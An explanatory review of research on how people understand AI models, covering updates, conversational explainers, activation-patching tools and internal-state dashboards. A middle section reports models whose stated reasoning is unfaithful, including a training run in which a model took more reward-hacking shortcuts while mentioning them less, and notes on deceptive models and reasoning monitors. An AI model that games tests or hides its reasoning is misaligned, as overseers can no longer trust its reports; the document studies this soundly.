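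In the second experiment, three groups first worked with an AI that was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time. They were then told that the researchers were updating the AI using everyone's feedback, and waited five seconds. Afterwards, everyone saw the same photographs, on which the AI had put 60% of its boxes in the right place. The three groups' own boxes overlapped with the AI's by almost the same amount on average, at 63%, 62% and 61%.

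Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear about an update. But everyone in the experiment heard about it, so the results can't show whether the announcement made the difference. Participants could also check each box by eye, whereas checking a kitchen rule could mean watching several videos, which gave Nourani's students more reason to rely on their impression of the AI.

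### What chatbot users notice after an update

Little research shows how chatbot users learn where a new version makes errors, and most of it examines what people post online. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026), a study of reviews of the app Character AI, notes that large-scale analyses linking version changes to users' reactions remain limited. Sanchez and colleagues include the study of mental models that keep changing among the open questions for their workshop.

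Reddit posts about chatbots show that people notice when a system changes. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) used language models to classify the sentiment and themes of 668,063 such posts, written between October 2022 and December 2025. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the share of negative posts about its models rose by 10.3 percentage points. People complained about disrupted routines for writing and coding and about inconsistent behaviour, and many mourned the loss of GPT-4o, the model it replaced. After the release of Claude 4, the share of negative posts about Anthropic's models fell by 10.5 points, as a coding tool built on the model became widely available.

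Reddit users are probably more technically minded than most chatbot users, and their complaints show that something bothered them but don't establish what changed in the model. The title of *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, a 2026 study of several GPT models, disputes a common complaint about GPT-4o's successors. The paper also reports finding no earlier published study that had measured such claims.

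Part of the anger was about the lack of notice. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes people who had put a lot of effort into adapting GPT-4o to their work. One wrote that losing it "without prior notice is a huge blow to business". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), another study of the campaign to keep GPT-4o, found users discussing notice periods, how quickly models were retired and whether the replacements were ready.

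Announcements can create wrong expectations too. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that when OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, the share of posts about a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19.4 percentage points, the largest change in any theme they measured. Many people wanted to know why they couldn't yet use the voice and video features they had seen in the demonstration.

Chat logs offer some evidence of how people adapt. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed about 140,000 conversations by 7,955 users, recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. They separated what people asked for from how they worded it, and found that wording settled into a pattern within three to five sessions. When 246 people moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their last few requests to the old model were worded almost uniformly. Their first requests to the new model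 differed from these earlier ones about as much as a beginner's early requests differ from each other.

Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a return to exploration. It may also reflect different tasks. People may have saved certain jobs for GPT-4, and the researchers found elsewhere in the data that people word requests differently depending on the task. These users had chosen GPT-4 themselves, so they knew the model had changed. The logs don't show whether they learned where GPT-4 failed.

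Zhu and colleagues report that OpenAI said GPT-5 performed better and was less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree with users), but that users found their usual prompts no longer worked as well. Users can't tell from a general claim of improvement which prompts to change. Developers publish release notes, but none of these studies tested whether they help people predict a new version's mistakes.

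### What a change notice should say

After an update, an explanation that used to be accurate can support a bad habit. The product has to at least tell users that the system has changed, which Pesenti and colleagues suspect may prompt people to look at its outputs afresh. But the tenant can't recheck everything, so the notice also has to name the tasks affected. One reason not to leave this to users is that those in the speech translation study missed a real difference between topics.

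The developer may already have much of the information needed to warn users, because calculating compatibility requires finding the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. For update A, those are the ten blue squares. The developer can then look for what these cases have in common and describe it in a warning.

The warning should tell people which habit to change. Suppose the tenant's chatbot has started to misread scanned leases, and the tenant has been putting its deadlines in letters without checking them. A useful notice would be: "Since the June update, deadlines taken from scanned leases are often wrong. Typed leases are not affected. Check the deadline against the lease before you send the letter." The notice would fit the task best if it appeared beside the deadline the next time the tenant attaches a scan. The tenant would probably never see it in release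 notes.

Users also need to know what an update has improved. If the new version leaves the deadline blank when there is no lease, a tenant who doesn't know this may keep avoiding the chatbot for those letters. In the Marvin example, the worker benefits from update A only after discovering both that small circles are now safe and that blue squares aren't.

Developers won't know every way a new version fails, especially when people use a chatbot for tasks that nobody tested. With permission, a product could run some of the tenant's earlier requests through the old and new versions and show where the answers differ. This would reveal changes in how the chatbot handles the kind of letters the tenant writes, but it would miss tasks the tenant has never tried and any change in the chatbot's behaviour partway through a conversation.

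## Asking a system about itself and testing what it says

A change notice can cover only the failures its developer has found. A tenant who wants to know something else, such as whether the chatbot would treat a lodger's agreement like a lease, has to ask it. Asking fits the tenant's workflow because the question goes in the same box as the request, but whether it gives the tenant an accurate mental model depends on how the software produces the answer.

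### Turning a question into a computation

Suppose a bank's program predicts that a loan applicant won't repay, and a loan officer asks, "Would the prediction change if she earned 500 more a month?" TalkToModel, a conversational explainer that Slack and colleagues introduced in 2023, handles questions like this by using a language model to translate them into commands. Here the command would be equivalent to "take this applicant, add 500 to her monthly income, and predict again". TalkToModel then runs the command on the bank's program and puts the result into words, such as "Yes, with the higher income the prediction is that she will repay."

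The language model might still add the 500 to her yearly income, for example, or the final sentence might overstate the result. But the middle step actually tests the bank's program, and an interface can display the command so that the officer sees what the software tested.

A chatbot normally answers a question about itself in the same way as it generates any other text. If the tenant asks, "Would you still have written 21 days without the lease?", the chatbot does not remove the lease and write the letter again to find out. Its reply may be right, but it will probably sound just as confident if it is wrong.

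### Chat compared with a dashboard

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested whether people understand and use an AI better when they can question it in conversation. Their 306 online participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using 11 facts about each, such as income and credit history. They first decided alone, then saw an AI's prediction and could change their decisions. The AI was right 70% of the time.

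One group saw only the prediction. A second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, each under its own tab:

- which facts counted most in this prediction
- how a given fact affects predictions in general
- the smallest change to the applicant that would reverse the prediction
- what the AI would predict for an altered applicant
- the sequence of steps that led to the prediction

The other three groups got the same explanations through chat. One group chose questions from buttons and menus. Another did the same, but the chat also steered them towards the three facts they had named as most important to their own decision, so that they would compare their reasons with the AI's. The third group could type anything, and a system built on GPT-4 picked a suitable explanation, ran it and described the result, much as TalkToModel does.

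| What people had | Average time | Correct decisions | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Gave up a wrong answer when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 22 minutes | 62% | 57% | 35% |
| Dashboard | 34 minutes | 65% | 29% | 50% |
| Chat with buttons | 52 minutes | 67% | 23% | 60% |
| Chat with buttons and steering | 45 minutes | 64% | 26% | 52% |
| Chat with a language model | 62 minutes | 63% | 11% | 48% |

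The differences in correct decisions were small enough to be due to chance, but all four groups with explanations abandoned right answers significantly more often than the group without them. People chatting with the language model did so significantly more often than people with the dashboard. They also spent almost three times as long on the study as people who saw only the prediction.

The last two columns rest on few decisions. An AI that is right 70% of the time is wrong about three applicants in ten, so nobody had more than about three chances to defend a right answer. Switching to the AI's answer was sometimes reasonable, since someone who adopted every prediction would have scored 70%, which is better than any group's average. But an hour of questions didn't help people tell good predictions from bad ones. That fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they let people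 check the answer. All five explanations described how the AI treated an applicant, and none could show whether the applicant would repay.

He and colleagues had also expected chat to improve understanding. Their abstract reports that it did, but their test found no significant difference between the dashboard and the two versions with buttons. On the one objective measure, people with the language model did worse than the other groups that had explanations. That measure is a little odd, though, because it compared the facts people said had influenced their own decisions with the facts that mattered most to the AI. Someone could know that the AI relied on credit history and still prefer to judge by income.

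The researchers suggest that interactive explanations create an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people feel they understand how something works until they have to explain it. People who felt they understood the AI tended to over-rely on it, but the experiment didn't test the illusion directly. The researchers also added the language-model group later, outside their preregistered plan. Still, the result casts some doubt on the idea that better conversation will fix poor explanations. The language-model version allowed the freest and most fluent conversation, and it produced the most overreliance even though its answers were based on the computation.

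Chat may still be a good way to find information. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries either a chatbot or a dashboard for exploring a factory's data. The chatbot used GPT-4o and a fixed set of functions to fetch machine signals, alarms and maintenance records. The managers asked about machines, not about the AI, so the study is evidence about chat as a way to find facts. Everyone did the same three tasks in order of difficulty, starting with finding the day of lowest consumption.

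| Task | Accuracy with chat | Accuracy with dashboard | Time with chat | Time with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 86% | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Medium | 87% | 83% | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Hard | 47% | 50% | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

Chat was clearly faster on the easy task. It may also have been more accurate, but the paper is inconsistent about whether that difference was significant. Neither interface had a clear advantage in speed or accuracy on the other two tasks. The managers still found chat less demanding on all three. That difference shrank by more than half between the easy task and the hard one but didn't disappear, although the paper's discussion says it did.

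Figliè and colleagues think that chat saves people from searching through screens, while a dashboard keeps several pieces of information in view at once, which matters more when there is a lot to compare. This is plausible, but the hard task always came last, so people also had time to get used to the dashboard first.

The managers were no more willing to act on the chatbot's information alone than on the dashboard's, but they were more willing to rely on the chatbot if they could verify its information with another tool. The researchers recommend combining chat with a visual overview and evidence that people can check. The tenant, for example, could ask "What happens without the lease?" and then see the two drafts side by side, with the deadlines marked. A chat reply describing the second draft would be quicker to read but would leave the tenant with nothing to compare.

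### A model that sets out to teach

In both experiments, people had to know what to ask. A tenant who assumes that the chatbot looks up every deadline has no reason to ask whether it does. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), all at Google DeepMind, propose that the model should take the initiative. Interpretability is the study of how AI models produce their outputs, and researchers usually do it by testing a model from outside or examining its internal workings. Under the proposal, the model would help with this work.

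Their definition has three parts. The model offers explanations and suggests things to explore without being asked. It does this over many turns of conversation. It also builds a picture of what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses it to help the user build a better picture of the model. They argue that without a picture of the user, a model can only guess what needs explaining, or explain everything at length.

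In the tenant's case, the chatbot might detect that the tenant has copied three deadlines into letters without checking them, including two it gave without a lease to work from. It could then write, "You seem to be relying on these dates. Shall I write this letter again without the lease, so you can see what changes?" After the second draft, it might prompt the tenant to guess what would happen with an electricity bill attached. A good human tutor does something similar, and this approach would reach people who would never open a panel.

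Kim and colleagues give more ambitious examples. One builds on work in which researchers taught chess grandmasters ideas extracted from AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human. They imagine a version that could talk, work out which ideas a player was close to grasping, and set puzzles to match. They also imagine researchers altering a model's internal workings while it explains what is happening, as neurosurgeons talk to patients who stay awake during brain surgery. A model trying to mislead the researchers would then have to keep its explanation consistent with what they could see inside it. Both examples are thought experiments, and the paper reports no tests of them.

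The paper acknowledges that a conversation can miss important behaviour because it covers only what the user and the model happen to raise. The method also needs a model that cooperates. If the model is deceptive, its explanations are especially unreliable, and the paper recommends examining its internal workings directly where the stakes are high. Even without deception, a model's picture of its user might change its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways.

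The third difficulty is evaluation. What the user says shapes what the model explains next, so two people never get the same lesson and researchers can't simply rerun one. Language models could partly replace human users in some tests. Unlike a diagram, a conversation also leaves nothing that several people can inspect and argue about. One proposed remedy is to have the model write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting.

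Asking people whether they understand would be a poor test of such teaching, because in the experiment with loan applicants, a feeling of understanding was associated with overreliance. During the conversation, the tenant could instead predict whether the next deadline will be right, though this would interrupt work on the letter.

There is another difficulty, which cooperation doesn't solve. A model may be entirely willing to explain itself and still get the explanation wrong.

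### Whether the explanation is true

Readers can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by how it sounds, because an invented account can be as clear and sensible as a true one. For example, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the rough size of the answer, another computed the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

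The model's answer was right, and its explanation described a correct way to do the sum, but not the way the model had done it. This is probably because the model learned to do sums and to explain them separately. The text it learned from contains many explanations of addition by people who carried the 1, and none by anything that added numbers the way the model does. For the same reason, a reply to "Why 21 days?" could cite clause 9 whether or not the model used that clause.

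Reasoning traces are more likely to be faithful, because the model generates its answer from text that includes the trace. But a trace can leave out things that influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured a particular option. When a hint changed the model's answer, the trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1.

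Both models are old, but newer training can create the same problem. Developers often penalise a model during training for shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly, such as code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty of this kind was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run did not contribute to any released model.

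Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in Cheng's series of forum posts, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), reports that during training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the traces, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

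Suppose that the number of shortcuts grew in line with the signs of them. For every 100 at the start there would then be 126 at the end, and

unmentioned shortcuts at the start = 0.112 × 100 ≈ 11

unmentioned shortcuts at the end = 0.364 × 126 ≈ 46

Anyone reading the model's traces would have thought it was becoming more honest, while its hidden shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run after Google had stopped the penalty from affecting the traces, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. This suggests that the penalty was the cause, though two small runs are limited evidence. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

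A year earlier, researchers from several AI companies and safety organisations had worried about this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), calling readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. They wrote about developers who read traces to catch misbehaviour, but lay readers depend on the same text and often see only a summary of it.

A trace is therefore more useful when it reveals a problem than when it doesn't. If the trace of the tenant's letter includes "no lease attached, so I'll assume 21 days", the tenant knows to check the deadline, but the tenant learns very little from a trace without such a line. A trace laid out in plain steps can also help people find mistakes, as the experiment by Lim and colleagues suggested, but finding none doesn't prove that the model reached its answer by those steps.

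The tenant can do better by testing the explanation. If the chatbot says the 21 days came from clause 9, the tenant can change the clause to 14 days and ask for the letter again. A new deadline of 14 days would be good evidence that the clause matters. If the letter still gives 21 days, the explanation was probably false. Running each version two or three times helps, since a chatbot can give different answers to the same request. The test takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of how language models work. TalkToModel runs the same kind of test on a bank's program.

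### Changing the model from the inside

Editing the lease shows that something in the input affects the answer, but it doesn't show how the model uses that information to produce the answer. Researchers study this by changing the model's activations, normally by writing code. PatchLens, a browser tool built by Lincroft and colleagues, lets people without a background in AI research change activations by dragging one box onto another.

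A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which changes the activations, a long list of numbers held for each token. PatchLens displays these as a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Each box shows a word instead of the numbers. To get the word, PatchLens applies the step that the model normally uses only after its last layer to turn activations into a choice of next token. This technique, called the logit lens, gives a rough reading of what information is present, but the model may not use that information.

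Changing the activations is a way to find out whether it does. The example that the researchers use goes like this, on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training):

1. The learner runs the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The model's next word is "Paris".
2. The learner runs a second prompt that differs as little as possible, "The Colosseum is in the city of". The next word is "Rome".
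3. In the first grid, the learner clicks on the box for "Tower" at layer 20. The words closest to its activations include "France" in first place and "Paris" in third.
4. The learner drags that box onto the second grid, to the box at layer 20 for "um", the last piece of "Colosseum".
5. PatchLens runs the second prompt again. When the model reaches that box, the software replaces its activations with the ones from "Tower" and lets the model carry on.
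6. A third grid appears, with colours marking the boxes that changed as a result. The next word is now "Paris".

If *h*(layer, token) stands for the activations in a box, the only change the learner made was

*h*(20, "um") in the Colosseum prompt ← *h*(20, "Tower") in the Eiffel Tower prompt

The prompt still contains "Colosseum", but the model completes it as if it were about the Eiffel Tower, so those activations carried enough information to change the city. This is better evidence than the model's own account would be, because the learner changed the activations and saw the result.

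A single test doesn't show that the model stores the city only in that box, or that the same box would matter for two other landmarks. Researchers repeat the test over many layers, tokens and pairs of prompts before they draw general conclusions. A test in which nothing changes is even harder to interpret. A researcher might conclude that the information is somewhere else, but a beginner can't tell whether that is the reason or whether the prompt was badly chosen or the tool is broken.

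### What 61 people did with it

Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive guide to the parts of a language model. Transformer Explainer runs GPT-2, a small and much older model. They recruited 61 people with no formal background in AI but at least some interest in how it works. In sessions of about an hour, 32 worked through a guided tutorial in PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer. Everyone then answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

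People who had used PatchLens got 7.4 questions right on average, and people who had used Transformer Explainer got 8.7. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.8 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.3 in favour of PatchLens. The study therefore couldn't detect a difference, but Transformer Explainer may well be better at teaching this material, while any advantage for PatchLens would have to be very small. Transformer Explainer also came out slightly ahead each time the researchers reran the comparison in a different way, including once without a question whose wording favoured it. Its users were more interested in learning about AI to begin with, which may explain part of the gap.

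The PatchLens users didn't seem to notice that they knew less. They rated their ability to explain the material at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the others. Their lowest-scoring topics included the difference between a confident answer and a correct one, and between producing a fact and looking it up. Each topic had only one or two questions, so the topic scores are weak evidence. But a tenant most needs to understand those two distinctions, and watching "Paris" rise through the layers of a grid might not teach them.

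The two groups differed far more in how they used the tools than in what they learned. Twenty-one of the 32 PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, for a total of 78. Only one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users did, and that person wrote a single prompt. Most of that group's prompts just added words to the tool's default sentence.

Many of the new prompts copied the form of an example. One unit of the tutorial has the model complete a sentence about the user's favourite colour, which the user claims to have mentioned earlier but never names in the prompt. The exercise demonstrates that the model has nothing to go on except the text in front of it. One participant then tried "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday". That is a good experiment, and its result would be useful to anyone who expects a chatbot to remember a lease from last month. (Many chatbots do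 now have a memory, which the models in PatchLens lack.)

The researchers conclude that people explore when a tool has shown them what kind of question to ask. That seems likely, but the comparison doesn't rule out simpler causes. Each unit of the PatchLens tutorial ended by suggesting that learners try their own prompt, and its grid stays empty until someone enters one. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already running, and nine of its 29 users never entered anything.

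PatchLens users also found the work slightly less demanding, with a median rating of 7 out of 10 compared with 8. They complained mostly about operating the tool, while the other group complained more about jargon. Both tools scored below the usual benchmark for acceptable usability. One person spent a long time on the drag-and-drop step and wrote, "I don't think I got it to work". The number of prompts people wrote is therefore a poor measure of how many of them changed an activation and understood the result.

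Seeing inside a model can also make people less confident that they understand it. In an early workshop, 13 philosophy graduate students used code instead of PatchLens. At the end, one student with some background in computer science wrote, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work". The researchers consider this a healthy correction, because the students who lost confidence had started out the most confident and were making competent observations.

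The study ended with the quiz, so it doesn't show that people would use a chatbot better afterwards. Lincroft and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on related lessons. Puppart and Aru found in 2025 that a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and where it fails didn't stop people from accepting its wrong recommendations, and made them ignore more of the right ones. Clerc and colleagues found in 2026 that a two-hour workshop made students better at rephrasing their questions and judging the answers.

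PatchLens also works only on models whose developers have published their parameters, and it runs them without the instructions, search tools and memory that surround a commercial chatbot. The tenant couldn't use it to find out where the 21 days came from. Editing clause 9 and running the letter again is easier and tests that question more directly.

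## Displays of a chatbot's internal state

PatchLens suits people who have set aside an hour to study a language model. The tenant, halfway through a letter, would need something readable at a glance, like a car's fuel gauge. In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) proposed that chatbots should have such dashboards. They argued that cars, ovens and coffee machines have instruments that show their internal state, whereas a chatbot has only its replies.

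They expected two sets of readings to be useful in almost any chatbot. The user model is the system's internal picture of the person it is talking to, including their age and nationality. The system model covers whatever inside the system relates to its own overall behaviour, such as whether it is producing fact or fiction.

Speakers of Portuguese can sometimes see part of the user model, because the language usually requires speakers to choose a gender for the person they address. In one conversation, ChatGPT used masculine forms while helping a woman choose clothes for a formal event, then switched to feminine forms when she mentioned a dress. In English, she could have read advice meant for a man without knowing it.

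Viégas and Wattenberg preferred plain dials and lights to cartoon faces, which would suggest more about the system than anyone can justify. They wanted sudden changes to stand out, and expected the hardest decision to be what to leave off the screen. For instance, a coding assistant may contain an accurate estimate of a programmer's skill, but some programmers would be insulted to see it.

They also thought that imperfect readings could be useful. On a Tesla's screen, nearby cars sometimes jump between lanes while the driver waits at a traffic light, which reminds the driver that the car's picture of the road is unreliable. Similarly, if a chatbot's reading wavered between "adult" and "child", the user would know to clear up the confusion.

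The proposal assumes that neural networks contain models of the world that people can find and read. There was some evidence for this; for example, researchers had trained a network only on transcripts of the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside it. But Viégas and Wattenberg called their essay speculative. They had run no user studies and had no specific evidence of a user model or a system model in any large chatbot.

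### Sliders for what a chatbot assumes

In 2024 they and several colleagues built the user half of the dashboard, called TalkTuner. It shows a chatbot's assumptions about the user's age, gender, education and social class beside the conversation, and updates them as the user and chatbot talk. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *black box* (2025), "Hi, how are you?" might change the displayed age from child to adolescent or adult, and a mention of a transistor radio might change it to older adult.

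The readings come from linear probes, simple classifiers that researchers train to predict a fact about the user from the model's activations. When a user changes a reading, the software changes the activations to match.

People who tried TalkTuner liked seeing these readings. They felt more in control, and the display helped them notice biased behaviour. These results are mostly about users' experience and don't show that users became better at predicting the chatbot's answers.

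The sliders do let users test whether the chatbot's assumptions about them affect its answers. Suppose the tenant's letter comes out oddly timid and the display shows that the chatbot has placed the tenant in the lower class. The tenant can move the slider to upper class and ask for the letter again. If the new draft is firmer, the assumption probably affected the first one. This is like editing clause 9 of the lease, except that the tenant is changing something that isn't in the request.

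### A chart of the chatbot's personality

The first displays meant to give users an accurate picture of the system came from the MIT Media Lab. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support by writing its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. The participants predicted how strongly their prompt would bring out traits such as empathy, humour and sycophancy. About half then saw a circular chart of the traits, which the software had calculated from the model's activations after it processed the prompt.

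People's predictions rose and fell with the scores for all 15 traits the researchers could analyse, but were significantly too high or too low for 11 of them. Compared with the scores, people overestimated empathy and honesty and underestimated sycophancy.

People gave the chart an average of 6.0 out of 7 for helpfulness and said they would want it again. One participant had asked for a truthful chatbot, saw on the chart that honesty "wasn't prioritized", and then received false information from the chatbot. But people with the chart didn't revise their prompts more often than people without it, end up with different chatbots, or feel better able to predict unintended behaviour.

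The group that saw the chart did trust their chatbots slightly more, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 5.1. That would be worrying in a safety tool that hadn't visibly improved anyone's judgement. But the evidence for this effect is weak, because their trust didn't rise significantly more during the session than the other group's.

The chart was also limited because it described the chatbot only as it was before the conversation started. A chatbot that starts out honest can become more flattering as the user reveals what they want to hear. The same researchers therefore built a version of the chart that changes with every message, which they describe in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026).

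### How a trait becomes a number

The new display runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with published parameters. It covers six traits, each with an opposite:

- empathetic or unempathetic
- toxic or respectful
- sycophantic or honest
- romantic or platonic
- robotic or human-like
- sophisticated or simplistic

The method treats each trait as a direction in the model's activations. To find the direction for empathy, the researchers made the model behave in opposite ways and measured the difference:

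1. Claude Sonnet 4.6, another AI model, wrote five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in a pair might ask for deep understanding and compassion, and the other for detachment and a focus on facts.
2. Llama answered 40 questions under each of the ten prompts, such as how it would support a friend who had just lost a job. This produced 400 answers.
3. A third model rated how much empathy each answer expressed, and the researchers discarded answers that didn't match their prompt.
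4. The researchers averaged the activations for the remaining empathetic answers, did the same for the unempathetic ones, and subtracted the second average from the first.

The result is a list of numbers, *v*, that points from unempathetic to empathetic. When a user sends a message, the software takes the activations at its last token, *a*, and calculates a score:

*s* = *a* · *v* / ‖*v*‖²

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. ‖*v*‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in *v*. The score measures how far the activations extend in the direction of empathy, as a multiple of the length of *v*.

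The real lists contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation works the same way with two. With invented figures:

average activations when empathetic = (2, 3)

average activations when unempathetic = (−1, −1)

*v* = (2, 3) − (−1, −1) = (3, 4)

‖*v*‖² = 3² + 4² = 25

Suppose the user writes "I've been feeling lonely" and the activations are (1, 3). Then

*s* = (1 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 25 = 15 / 25 = 0.6

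The user then asks about a pension and the activations change to (1, −2):

*s* = (1 × 3 + (−2) × 4) / 25 = −5 / 25 = −0.2

Because some traits produce bigger scores than others, the software divides each score by the most extreme score for that side of the trait in simulated conversations. If the extremes for empathy were 1.2 and −0.8, and the model's score moved from 0.6 to −0.2, the user would see "empathetic" at 50% and then "unempathetic" at 25%. The software can do this before the model begins its reply, since it needs only the activations from the user's message.

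To check the scores, the researchers had Claude write system prompts that asked for each trait at ten levels. The requested level accounted for at least 90% of the variation in scores on all six traits. The effect of users' messages varied more by trait. In simulated conversations with a chatbot set up as an assistant, a message designed to bring out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 on average, but one designed to bring out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06.

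### A display that keeps up with the conversation

The chart sits to the left of the chat. Each trait has a wedge that extends further from the centre as its score rises, with desirable traits on a green background and potentially harmful ones on red. Below the chart, a second panel shows one trait's history as a line of dots, one for each message. Clicking a dot restores the chart from that moment and scrolls the chat to that message.

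Since several traits change at once, the software selects the one that changed most. The history panel switches to that trait, a note such as "Behavioral Swing: Empathetic" appears under the user's message, and the relevant message, dot and wedge pulse gently. This is close to what Viégas and Wattenberg wanted for sudden changes.

Karny and colleagues tested the display on 246 people, each of whom had two ten-minute conversations. One was with an assistant, and the other was with a "bold, independent" chatbot that would play any character the user proposed. Nobody had a display in the first conversation. For the second, the researchers divided people at random into three groups:

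| Group | People | What they saw beside the chat |
|---|---|---|
| No display | 81 | A list of the traits and their definitions |
| Fixed display | 85 | A chart calculated from the system prompt, which never changed |
| Updated display | 80 | A chart that changed after every message, with the history panel and the cues |

Before each conversation, people read the chatbot's system prompt and rated it on the six traits, from −10 to +10. They rated the chatbot again afterwards. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from −1 to 1 and compared them with the scores from the activations:

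error = √(average over the six traits of (rating − score)²)

Someone who was six points out on every trait would have an error of 0.6.

People without a display did about that badly in the first conversation, and did worse after talking to the chatbot than before. Their average error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing chatbot. The paper gives no significance test for the rise, but ten minutes of conversation did not bring people's ratings closer to the scores.

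In the second conversation, people with either display had lower errors than people without one. On the main measure, which compared people's final ratings with the average score across the conversation, the effect was modest (*d* = −0.36, where negative values mean less error). The typical person with a display did better than about 64% of people without one. On the same measure, people with the updated display did better than people with the fixed one (*d* = −0.32).

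If errors varied by a similar amount in all three groups, these two figures imply an effect of roughly −0.5 for the updated display and −0.2 for the fixed one. The fixed display may therefore have had little effect by itself. The updated display had no significant advantage over the fixed one when the researchers compared people's ratings with the scores at the start or end of the conversation instead of the average.

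The displays helped most with the role-playing chatbot, which was harder to judge. People without a display became more confident during the study that they could predict a chatbot's behaviour, by 0.4 points out of 7, while people with one did not. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the displays limited overconfidence, although they don't report directly comparing the groups' changes in confidence.

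People with the updated display said they looked at it much more often than people with the fixed one did, but they found it less clear. Both displays appear automatically beside the conversation, so they fit the workflow better than a separate panel would. However, a chart that changes with every message competes with the reply for the user's attention.

### The participant who called the chatbot kind

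P224, a participant with the updated display, talked to the role-playing chatbot about making friends and getting work as an audiobook narrator. P224 looked at the chart but decided not to use it, saying that reading the replies was enough to tell whether the chatbot was being honest or toxic. P224 described the chatbot as "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible empathy rating.

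The empathy score was below zero after every message, averaging −0.38. It fell to −0.64 at the sixth message, and the display flagged the drop as a swing. By the researchers' measure, P224 was less accurate than almost nine in ten participants. They use the case to illustrate what happens when someone relies on the text alone.

But they also acknowledge that the replies read as supportive. If a chatbot gives a lonely person kind and helpful answers, it isn't obvious that the person is wrong to call it kind. The researchers would answer that the text doesn't always reveal the model's internal state. For example, a model might be set to agree with a user at the expense of the facts without any sign of this in its tone. The best reason to display internal state is to reveal such gaps, so a mismatch between the score and the text doesn't prove that the score is wrong.

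The empathy score might be wrong, though, because of how the researchers built it. Their example of an unempathetic prompt asked the model to focus only on facts. A question about how to break into audiobook narration calls for facts, so it could push the score towards "unempathetic" even if the reply is warm. Two of the other participants they describe fit this pattern. In one conversation, the score dropped sharply when the user asked about a retirement account. In the other, it averaged −0.46 while the user asked about national politics and retirement savings.

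The scores' zero point may also be in the wrong place, because the direction *v* depends only on the difference between the two averages. In the example above, subtracting (3, 4) from both averages gives (−1, −1) for empathetic answers and (−4, −5) for unempathetic ones. The direction is still (3, 4), but the average empathetic answer now scores −0.28, and the chart would label it "unempathetic". The researchers' main check can't rule this out, because they tested only whether scores rise with the requested level of a trait.

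In one case, however, the hidden scores do seem to have tracked something a reader could notice. P146 had the fixed display, which showed a very slightly empathetic assistant throughout, but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy at −0.7. The hidden scores, which P146 couldn't see, had dropped to −0.65 partway through the conversation and averaged about −0.5 from then on.

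### Whether matching the display means understanding the chatbot

The test measured accuracy against the same scores that the display showed, so someone could do well by copying the chart, even if the chart was wrong. A lower error shows that people took in the display, but it doesn't show that they understood the chatbot's behaviour.

Karny and colleagues reply that the result can't be due to people seeing the answer. They argue that people had to judge the whole conversation, which meant combining information from many messages, while a single reading of the chart would have shown only one moment.

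This reply is partly convincing, because the final chart didn't display the average, so people with the updated display had to remember or work out roughly where each trait had been. But the history panel plotted every score for a trait, so they could still get the average from the display by estimating the middle of a line of dots, without any idea of what the chatbot would do next.

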